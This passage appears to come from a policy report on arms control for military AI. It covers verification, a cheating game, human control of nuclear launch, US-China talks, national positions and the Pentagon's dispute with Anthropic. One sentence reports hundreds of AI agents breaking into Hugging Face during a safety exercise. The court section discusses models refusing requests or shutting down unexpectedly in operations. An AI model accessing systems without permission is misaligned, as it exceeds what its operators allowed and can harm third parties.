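Poor relations between the superpowers cannot fully explain these failures, because in 1987 the same governments agreed to intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles. States sometimes accept inspectors when the inspections reveal little about the rest of their military. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

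Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They rated 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. That record is impressive, but they rated the cases themselves, and only five of the cases are in the dead zone. One of those five is motor vehicles since 1885, which they count as strong support because no agreement exists, though states may never have wanted one.

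AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they place it in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a program's military purpose would probably be in its code, and governments would refuse to show it because it might reveal other weapons or commercial secrets. This reasoning is persuasive, but the dataset supports it less than it seems to, because they excluded technologies that merely enhance other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

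Their prediction also treats AI as a single technology. Outsiders can recognise a loitering munition such as the Harpy without reading its software, and two neighbours could agree to keep such munitions away from their border. This resembles the alternative that Vaynman and Volpe recommend, regulating what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state can then respond to a breach only after the damage is done.

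### What nuclear arms control suggests

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons, two of them hopeful. The first hopeful lesson is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build institutions around them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; nine have them today. The second is that organised groups of experts can prepare the way for agreements. In the 1960s, American scientists and strategists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and discussed this with Soviet colleagues before the two governments limited such defences in 1972.

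Maas's remaining lesson concerns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however careful their operators are. Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to such accidents, so he considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. If he is right, two rivals could both keep a person in the loop and still clash by accident.

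The nuclear comparison probably makes the spread of military AI look easier to limit than it is. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive to make and hard to hide. That difficulty reinforced the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, but a norm against some kind of software would have no similar physical barrier to support it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) looked at a wider range of weapons. In a later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they explain that arms control has to be desirable and feasible. States want to control a weapon when it seems more horrible than useful. They may think it horrible because it causes inhumane injuries, kills indiscriminately or threatens political stability. Most governments gave up chemical weapons, which had limited value for modern armies, but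 the nuclear powers kept weapons that are far more destructive. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree clearly on what they are giving up, whether they can comply and check that others do, and how many have to take part.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but states might prohibit or regulate particular uses. By their criteria, the prospects for limiting most uses look poor, because armed forces expect great benefits from AI, many countries can develop it, and delegations in Geneva have spent years just on how to define an autonomous weapon.

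### A game of restraint and cheating

A game with invented numbers illustrates how much limits on military AI depend on detecting cheating. Each year, two rivals decide whether to keep an approval step in their targeting software. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one secretly drops it, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both drop it and race, each gets 2. In a single year, dropping the step gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both drop it and get 2.

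Repetition can change this. Suppose that in each year of cheating the victim finds out with probability *p*, and that discovery ends cooperation for good. A state that cheats once gains 1 immediately, but with probability *p* it then loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 from racing instead of 3 from restraint. Let *w* be the weight a government gives next year's payoff relative to the same payoff this year. Losing 1 in every later year then amounts to a loss of *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint can hold if *p* × *w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 1, which means *w* must be at least 1/(1 + *p*).

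| Yearly chance of detecting a cheat | Minimum weight on next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 |

If violations are always detected, a government can find restraint worthwhile even if it cares only half as much about next year as about this one. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, it has to care at least 83 per cent as much. Leaders who expect to lose office or go to war soon may not care that much about next year. Even if both governments care enough, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because each will race if it expects the other to.

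The game assumes that both states have the same payoffs, that these never change, that a year of cheating never brings a decisive advantage, and that nobody raises a false alarm. If false alarms end cooperation in a fraction *f* of the years in which both sides are honest, the minimum weight becomes 1/(1 + *p* − 2*f*). With detection at 20 per cent, false alarms in 5 per cent of honest years raise this minimum from 0.83 to 0.91. False alarms in 10 per cent of honest years raise it to 1, which makes restraint impossible for any government that values next year less than this one.

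Inspections can also expose secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe point out. Suppose inspectors raise the chance of detection from 20 to 100 per cent, but the loss of secrets leaves each side worse off by 0.8 a year. Mutual restraint is then worth only 2.2, barely more than racing, and the minimum weight is 0.83 again. The two governments would gain nothing by admitting foreign inspectors to their command posts.

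The game fits war worst because a state could keep the approval step in peacetime and remove it in the first hour of fighting, when future cooperation hardly matters. Rivals have sometimes kept limits even in total war. The main armies in Europe had poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, partly because each expected retaliation in kind. But retaliation depends on detecting the violation, and soldiers who would recognize a gas attack might never learn that the missile that hit them was fired without human approval.

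### Confidence-building measures and shared tests

If rivals cannot verify a limit on military AI, they may still be able to reduce misunderstandings about the technology. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, collects ideas for doing so. For example, rivals could hold talks between their armed forces and exchange information about how they test their systems. They could also mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, or keep these vehicles out of agreed areas.

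The precedent Horowitz and Scharre discuss in most detail is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their navies would stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, signal their intentions and meet regularly to discuss incidents. Neither navy gave up a ship or let inspectors aboard. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which could state, for example, how a drone should behave when it meets a foreign warship. Other states could observe that behavior without inspecting the drone.

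In the game, measures like these help mainly by preventing false alarms, and do little to make cheating less tempting. A navy that knows how a rival's drone behaves when it loses its radio link is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Governments can give misleading information, but this matters less for rules about behaviour, because other navies will notice at sea if a navy announces one procedure and follows another.

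Shared test standards would address Scharre's worry about unreliable systems. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, 2020) includes a possible way to standardise how states certify military AI. A state has some interest in its rival's weapons working properly, since it could be the victim when they don't. In the 1960s, American officials publicly described the locks that prevented unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them. But good test methods also help a rival build better weapons, and test results show where a system is weak. States will probably share general methods long before they share results.

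### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear powers have found one limit on military AI easiest to accept, a promise that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made this promise jointly in 2022. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that China's official summary made the same point. The article called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI prudently.

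The promise does well on Scharre and Lamberth's criteria. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and few uses of AI seem more frightening than a machine that could start a nuclear war. The military value of such a machine is also doubtful, because a state with missiles hidden on submarines can retaliate even if its leaders take time to decide. In the game, a lower military value makes cheating less tempting. If the payoff from secretly handing the decision to a computer were 3.1 instead of 4, the minimum weight at a 20 per cent chance of detection would fall from 0.83 to 0.33. China has refused to negotiate cuts in nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, but a promise about human control would not require cuts.

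Some governments may value automation more because their leaders fear being killed in a first strike and want to be sure that retaliation would follow. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose but left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A 2022 North Korean law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not necessarily mean that a computer would launch the strike, but it shows why a weaker state might be reluctant to promise that a computer never will.

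The promise is also nearly impossible to verify. Nuclear command software has only one use, so in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, inspecting it would reveal little about a state's other forces. But the software itself is among a state's most sensitive secrets, and no government is likely to let a rival examine it. How integrated a technology is therefore doesn't fully predict how damaging disclosure would be, because some technologies are too sensitive to show even when inspecting them would reveal nothing else.

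The wording also leaves gaps. A president could make the final decision after AI had identified the attack, estimated its size and recommended a response. A promise about the decision to launch does not cover what a weapon does on its way to the target. Russia is developing an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, that could travel a long way after people had launched it. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted states to prohibit nuclear-armed vehicles with no one aboard.

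In resolution 80/23 of December 2025, the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. More than 110 states voted in favour and over 40 abstained. The United States and Russia were among the fewer than 10 that voted against. The American vote may still be consistent with the Lima statement, since a government can accept a principle and object to the General Assembly's advice on its nuclear forces. But the vote suggests that nuclear powers prefer to promise human control in their own words, without other states reviewing how they keep that promise.

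### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Lima statement did not quickly lead to anything more detailed. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Financial reported that they were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions.

President Donald Trump and Xi began a new process when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council described the same two measures but called the technology AI. Both governments said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, but neither mentioned weapons.

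On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". That phrase could include military AI, but the rest of the agenda is what civilian regulators would discuss.

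The incident channel may matter more for military purposes than its description suggests. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. This has already happened within the United States, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation through the channel could prevent the kind of false alarm that makes restraint impossible in the game.

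Much of the channel does not yet exist. Triolo said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

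Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". By the American account, the two leaders have discussed military AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue they set up in September has done so.

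Bessent's descriptions also differ in which decisions they cover. He spoke of "any military decisions", but said too that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, a general could order an offensive and let software choose every target without breaking the agreement. Liao, the China specialist, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

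On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). Press accounts of the text do not mention AI in nuclear command, even though China and the United States had already agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported Putin saying that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

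Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put the Shenzhen agreement in writing there, their officials would have to choose whether the text refers to "any" military decision or a "major" one.

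## How governments and their suppliers interpret responsible use

Most international texts on military AI leave their most important words undefined. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, describe the American declaration and the output of the CCW and the REAIM summits as "overlapping, non-binding lists of principles". Each government decides for itself what the principles require, and the companies that build the systems decide many of the details. Governments and companies disagree about whether responsible use requires more than obeying the law, and about who has the right to decide.

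### China and control by the Party

In 2018 China told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its position paper that year described such weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceeded people's expectations. A loitering munition that its operator can call off does not fit this description, so China could support the ban and still keep such munitions. The ban would also have left states free to develop the weapons it covered.

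In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's view of how people and machines should share decisions. They attribute this to the different routines of the institutions involved. Scientists and companies want to develop AI, the armed forces want to use it, and diplomats want China to look responsible. On this account, China's vagueness in Geneva is partly a compromise among Chinese institutions.

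Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, see more deliberate strategy in it. They mapped the debate inside China from official, military and academic sources, and found three principles:

- Ethics is not universal, and each sovereign state sets its own framework.
- Humans must control military AI, under the leadership of the Communist Party.
- Ambiguity is useful, because it lets China cooperate abroad while protecting its national security.

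"Human control" means something different in China because the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and political officers serve alongside commanders. The American formula requires a commander to exercise appropriate judgement, while the Chinese one requires force to follow the leadership's orders. If a swarm of drones chose its own targets, a campaigner against autonomous weapons would object that nobody had considered the people it killed. A Party theorist might object that the swarm could do something the leadership had not authorised. If engineers could guarantee the swarm's obedience, that would resolve only the theorist's objection.

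The Party's version of human control can still produce restraint, since a leadership that worries about disobedient officers has good reason to distrust unpredictable software. But it gives a junior officer no obvious right to refuse a target. When Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control, he could have meant control by the Party's leaders.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson conclude that Chinese authors actively debate the ethics of military AI on their own political terms. Those authors write under censorship, so their work shows which positions the Party tolerates but may not show what its planners think. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) reports considerable admiration in China for American leadership in AI, and a focus on catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it. This sense of weakness may be another motive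 for China's ambiguity, because a government that believes it is behind has little reason to accept precise limits yet.

### Russia and great-power status

Russia says that each state should choose its own forms of human control. An obvious explanation is that it wants autonomous weapons and no rules that might restrict them. In *Great Power Identity in Russia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze argued that ideas about status also guide its position. She interpreted Russian statements to the CCW from 2014 to 2022 and found two recurring elements of Russia's view of itself as a great power. It wants a world with several centres of power and recognition from other states as an equal participant in global affairs.

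On this reading, Russia would object to a treaty that other states wrote without it, even if the treaty deprived it of no useful weapon. Its conduct in March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, fits this account. The Russian delegation complained that flight bans kept its officials from reaching Geneva and refused to let the CCW's experts formally open their meeting, so the experts met informally.

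The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a state that wants a veto and a state that wants recognition would both defend a forum that works by consensus. But they have different implications for what might change Russia's position. If Russia mainly wants the weapons, only a change in their military value is likely to matter. If it also wants status, it might concede more in a format where it sits beside the United States and China. The three countries' joint declaration in Shenzhen was a weak test of this, and Putin's remark that nobody would have to comply with the declaration was discouraging.

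### The United States from 2020 to 2026

The American position has changed the most. The Pentagon adopted its five principles in 2020, and in June 2022 it published a *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which gave particular offices tasks in testing, purchasing, training and oversight. The directive on autonomous weapons of January 2023 referred to the principles, and the Political Declaration later that year presented many of them to other states. A White House framework of October 2024 added some prohibitions, including one that barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

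In these documents, "responsible" meant conditions that the government imposed on itself beyond what the law required. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the name the defence department had used since the previous September. Its section on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The section instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The strategy also described moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned systems, and set a goal of bringing new models into service within 30 days of their public release.

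The "any lawful use" clause makes the law the only limit a supplier can rely on. Liivoja inferred from earlier lists of principles that their drafters considered lawfulness necessary but not sufficient. Hegseth's strategy treats it as sufficient, at least in dealings with suppliers. Because the directive on autonomy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, the clause can cover weapons that select and attack people by themselves.

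Defenders of the change can point out that the law of war is demanding and the clause does not repeal the department's own rules. An autonomous weapon may still need a senior review before the army can field it. But the department can rewrite those rules at any time. A supplier that accepted the clause in January because the department's directive seemed strict enough would have learned in June that the president had ordered an update to it.

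Fear of falling behind a rival recurs throughout the strategy, which gives some support to a rationalist explanation. Domestic politics probably matters too, since dropping "equitable" AI and mocking idealism does little to speed up targeting systems but clearly distinguishes this administration from the last one.

### Regulation and rearmament in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is among the strictest laws on AI, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can buy a program that recognises people in drone video even if the program doesn't meet the Act's requirements, though the Act would normally apply if a border police force bought the same program for ordinary policing.

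EU funding rules contain a firmer limit. Under the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, the EU cannot pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against people. The rule is binding, carries a financial penalty, and uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 coined. But it covers only projects that seek the fund's money, so a member state can still pay for such a weapon itself. The rule also leaves room for defensive countermeasures.

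European governments have begun to rearm. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed a plan to mobilise up to €800 billion for defence, including €150 billion in loans. The fund's condition matters less as national governments spend more of this money themselves. Europe's strong support for the REAIM texts is consistent with both policies, since under those texts a government can buy military AI and describe the purchase as responsible.

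### Concerns in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East

Before the A Coruña summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, facilitated five regional consultations for the Spanish, South Korean and Dutch governments. They took place in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Afina, who attended all five, summarises what participants said. She concludes that there is no single route to responsible governance, because regions differ in their security problems, legal traditions and technology. Participants agreed more than they had in 2024 on some priorities, such as complying with international law, involving industry and turning principles into practice.

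The meaning of "military domain" varied. In the Latin American and Caribbean consultation, the organisers widened it to include policing, border security and organised crime, to reflect the region's circumstances. This changes which law matters most. Humanitarian law lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but it applies only in armed conflict. Police, and soldiers doing police work, come under human rights law, which allows intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Using a list of suspects for targeting might therefore be lawful in a war but could be unlawful against a drug gang. The European Union takes almost the opposite approach to military and police use, exempting military use but not police use from its main AI law.

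Participants in every region raised concerns about capacity. They described unequal access to expertise, data, infrastructure and institutions, which shapes how states see the risks and what they can do about them. UNIDIR also ran an exercise in which participants decided what assurances to demand when buying systems for electronic warfare, surveillance by drone swarms and decision support. A ministry with only a few software engineers may have to accept the seller's test report because it cannot check these assurances itself, as a rich ministry can.

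Unequal access to data can also lead to bias. Software trained mainly on data from European battlefields might misjudge a pickup truck in the Sahel, where farmers and armed groups drive the same trucks, and the seller may never have tested the software there. American policy could make this worse. If the Pentagon no longer presses its suppliers to minimise unintended bias, foreign buyers of the same software will have to press them instead, with much less bargaining power.

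Participants also worried that armed groups would obtain AI, that it could escalate crises between nuclear powers, and that supply chains were insecure. Their complaints about exclusion were partly about the forum, since many states preferred to discuss the subject in the United Nations rather than in initiatives outside it. RSIS rejected the explanation that few states signed in A Coruña because governments had shifted their attention to New York, but this preference lends it some support. The timing of the consultations was also a problem. The Latin American and Caribbean consultation took place in New York and online on 8 and 9 December, only eight weeks before the summit, while Europeans and North Americans had met in June.

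South Korea and Spain, which have both hosted REAIM summits, funded Afina's study. Governments that saw no point in the process had little reason to attend the study's consultations, so the consultations are better evidence of what interested states want than of why others stayed away.

### How companies shape the rules

Participants in every region told UNIDIR that companies play a decisive role in military AI. Their influence begins long before anyone fires a weapon. A designer decides whether an officer sees the evidence before or after the software's recommendation. A contract settles whether the army may inspect the training data and who pays for new tests after an update. Many AI companies also have usage policies that list prohibited uses of their products. For a small country that buys its software abroad, such a policy may be more specific than any declaration its government has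 endorsed.

Companies also advise the officials who write public rules. *Constructing Expertise* (Bode and Huelss, 2023) examines this in the European Union, which had largely left military AI out of its formal rule-making, the "front door". Bode and Huelss argue that corporate experts helped to shape what counted as appropriate through a "back door". For instance, the EU's foreign policy chief convened a panel of technology executives in 2018 that discussed autonomous weapons. Governments need such advice because companies know how the systems work, but executives who explain what is technically possible can also influence what officials consider reasonable to ask.

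The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. He helped to draft its "red lines", uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons. He recalled that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives then insisted on removing "red lines" too. This is one participant's account, but it is consistent with the published guidelines, which list autonomous weapons among "critical concerns".

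In *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling*, Elke Schwarz argues that venture capital, which funds young companies in the hope of very fast growth, is changing military norms. Traditional arms makers usually develop a weapon after a government orders it, whereas venture-backed firms build a product first and then have to create demand for it.

Investors press military AI suppliers to grow quickly. Suppose a fund invests equal amounts in ten companies and wants to triple its money. If seven fail completely and two only return the money invested in them, the tenth must return 28 times the fund's investment in it. A company that sells a few carefully tested systems each year is unlikely to grow that much. Its investors will want large orders soon, so they have reason to tell governments that war is coming, that rivals are ahead and that slow procurement is dangerous. Schwarz worries that officials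 will then treat speed and scale as military virtues in themselves, and caution as a failure.

Venture funding has advantages for armed forces. Investors bear the cost of products that fail, and new firms can offer cheaper alternatives to contractors that have sometimes delivered weapons years late. The war in Ukraine increased demand for drones and software just as investors were becoming interested, so it is hard to say how much of the new urgency came from finance. Anthropic's case also complicates Schwarz's account, because the company grew on venture capital yet risked its military business over two restrictions.

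### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The following account of the negotiations comes mainly from facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called undisputed. In July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or enforce the limits by technical means.

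In the autumn the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In defending them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee.

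On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

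Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to dictate how the armed forces fight. Hegseth said Anthropic's true aim was to "seize veto power" over operational decisions, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

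Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close". On 2 March Michael had written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, in which he argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and that it had asked for an approval role in operations. He later explained that, at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the department could call them in real time to seek an exception to a red line.

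The department has a reasonable complaint about that offer, even if Anthropic meant it as flexibility, because a commander who must telephone a company during an attack does not fully control her own operation. But the offer applied only to exceptions to the two prohibited uses, and the record before the district court contained no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in anything else.

### What the courts decided

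Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the department's access to AI during a war. The two courts then reached opposite results:

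| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law in question | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires hostile intent | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give the company a hearing first | Violated the Constitution | Procedural error that made no difference |
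| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the earlier ruling without rejecting it. But the judges also interpreted the same events differently.

According to the law firm Steptoe's commentary *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The district court, which had heard about similar incidents, noted that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had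 worked promptly to resolve them. It also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in an operation that one of the company's executives had reportedly questioned.

The judges also differed over what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the department was running it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

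Katsas's worry is legitimate. A company can train a model to refuse some requests, and because those refusals stay with the model wherever it runs, they can stop a program in mid-battle, which a contract term cannot do. The department and its contractors test each new version of Claude before using it, which would catch many of these refusals, though no test covers every situation. But the same risk applies to any large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Anthropic stood out because the department distrusted it, and the district court thought this distrust came from the company's public criticism.

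At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's "lack of trust in the vendor" could be enough, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* put it. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, arguing that the law the majority applied also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed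 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had been reported by 4 December.

Neither side has softened its position in public. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is much broader than the two restrictions the district court found Anthropic had insisted on. The department's conduct has also been inconsistent. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the armed forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

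### Whether companies should set limits

The main argument against such limits is based on democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology poses a danger even if it means no harm.

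Ukraine was depending on Elon Musk's Starlink satellite internet service in 2022 when Musk refused a request to extend it to the coast of Crimea, where Ukrainian forces wanted to use it to attack Russian ships. Musk said he feared a major escalation. Whether or not he was right, a businessman whom no voter could remove had decided whether another country's operation could go ahead.

The limits companies set are also fragile. Google abandoned its list of prohibited uses, and a firm that keeps one can lose business to competitors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

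Nobody disputes that a company may decline to sell, and the district court stressed that the department was equally free to choose another supplier. A firm that states its limits before signing gives the government time to find an alternative, unlike one that interrupts a service during an attack. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. Punishing a company for announcing its limits could also discourage others from admitting what their products do badly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military requirements.

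Suppliers also know things about their products that their customers don't. If engineers have watched a model misidentify objects in thousands of tests, an army should want to know that before connecting the model to a weapon. This argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which rests on a claim about reliability. The department could check the claim by having independent testers measure Claude's errors, and the company would have to reconsider its limit if the results were good enough.

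The argument doesn't apply to surveillance. Engineers have no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have, and better software would make the problem worse. Anthropic argues here that Congress has not caught up with the technology. A refusal can give legislators time and draw their attention to the gap, but in a democracy they should be the ones to close it.

Legislators could restrict military AI without any supplier's help. An "any lawful use" clause lets the US defense department use a model for anything the law allows, so a new legal limit on military AI would change what every such contract permits. If Congress passed the Senate's draft requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, the department would have to comply whichever company's model it had bought.

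## What citizens and soldiers think of military AI

Legislators who want to restrict military AI need voters to support them, or at least not to object, and a restriction achieves little if soldiers ignore it. Most explanations of restraint therefore depend partly on the attitudes of citizens and soldiers. Rationalists expect elected leaders to avoid weapons that would lose them votes. Constructivists treat a widespread feeling that a weapon is wrong as a sign that a norm exists. Practice theorists pay more attention to soldiers, who can reduce a required check to a formality or refuse to use a system they distrust.

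Public opinion also matters to campaigners for a legal reason. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, the "dictates of public conscience" protect people in war even where no treaty covers the case. Campaigners argue that if most people find autonomous weapons repugnant, governments should prohibit them. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret the clause.

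### Opposition in the polls

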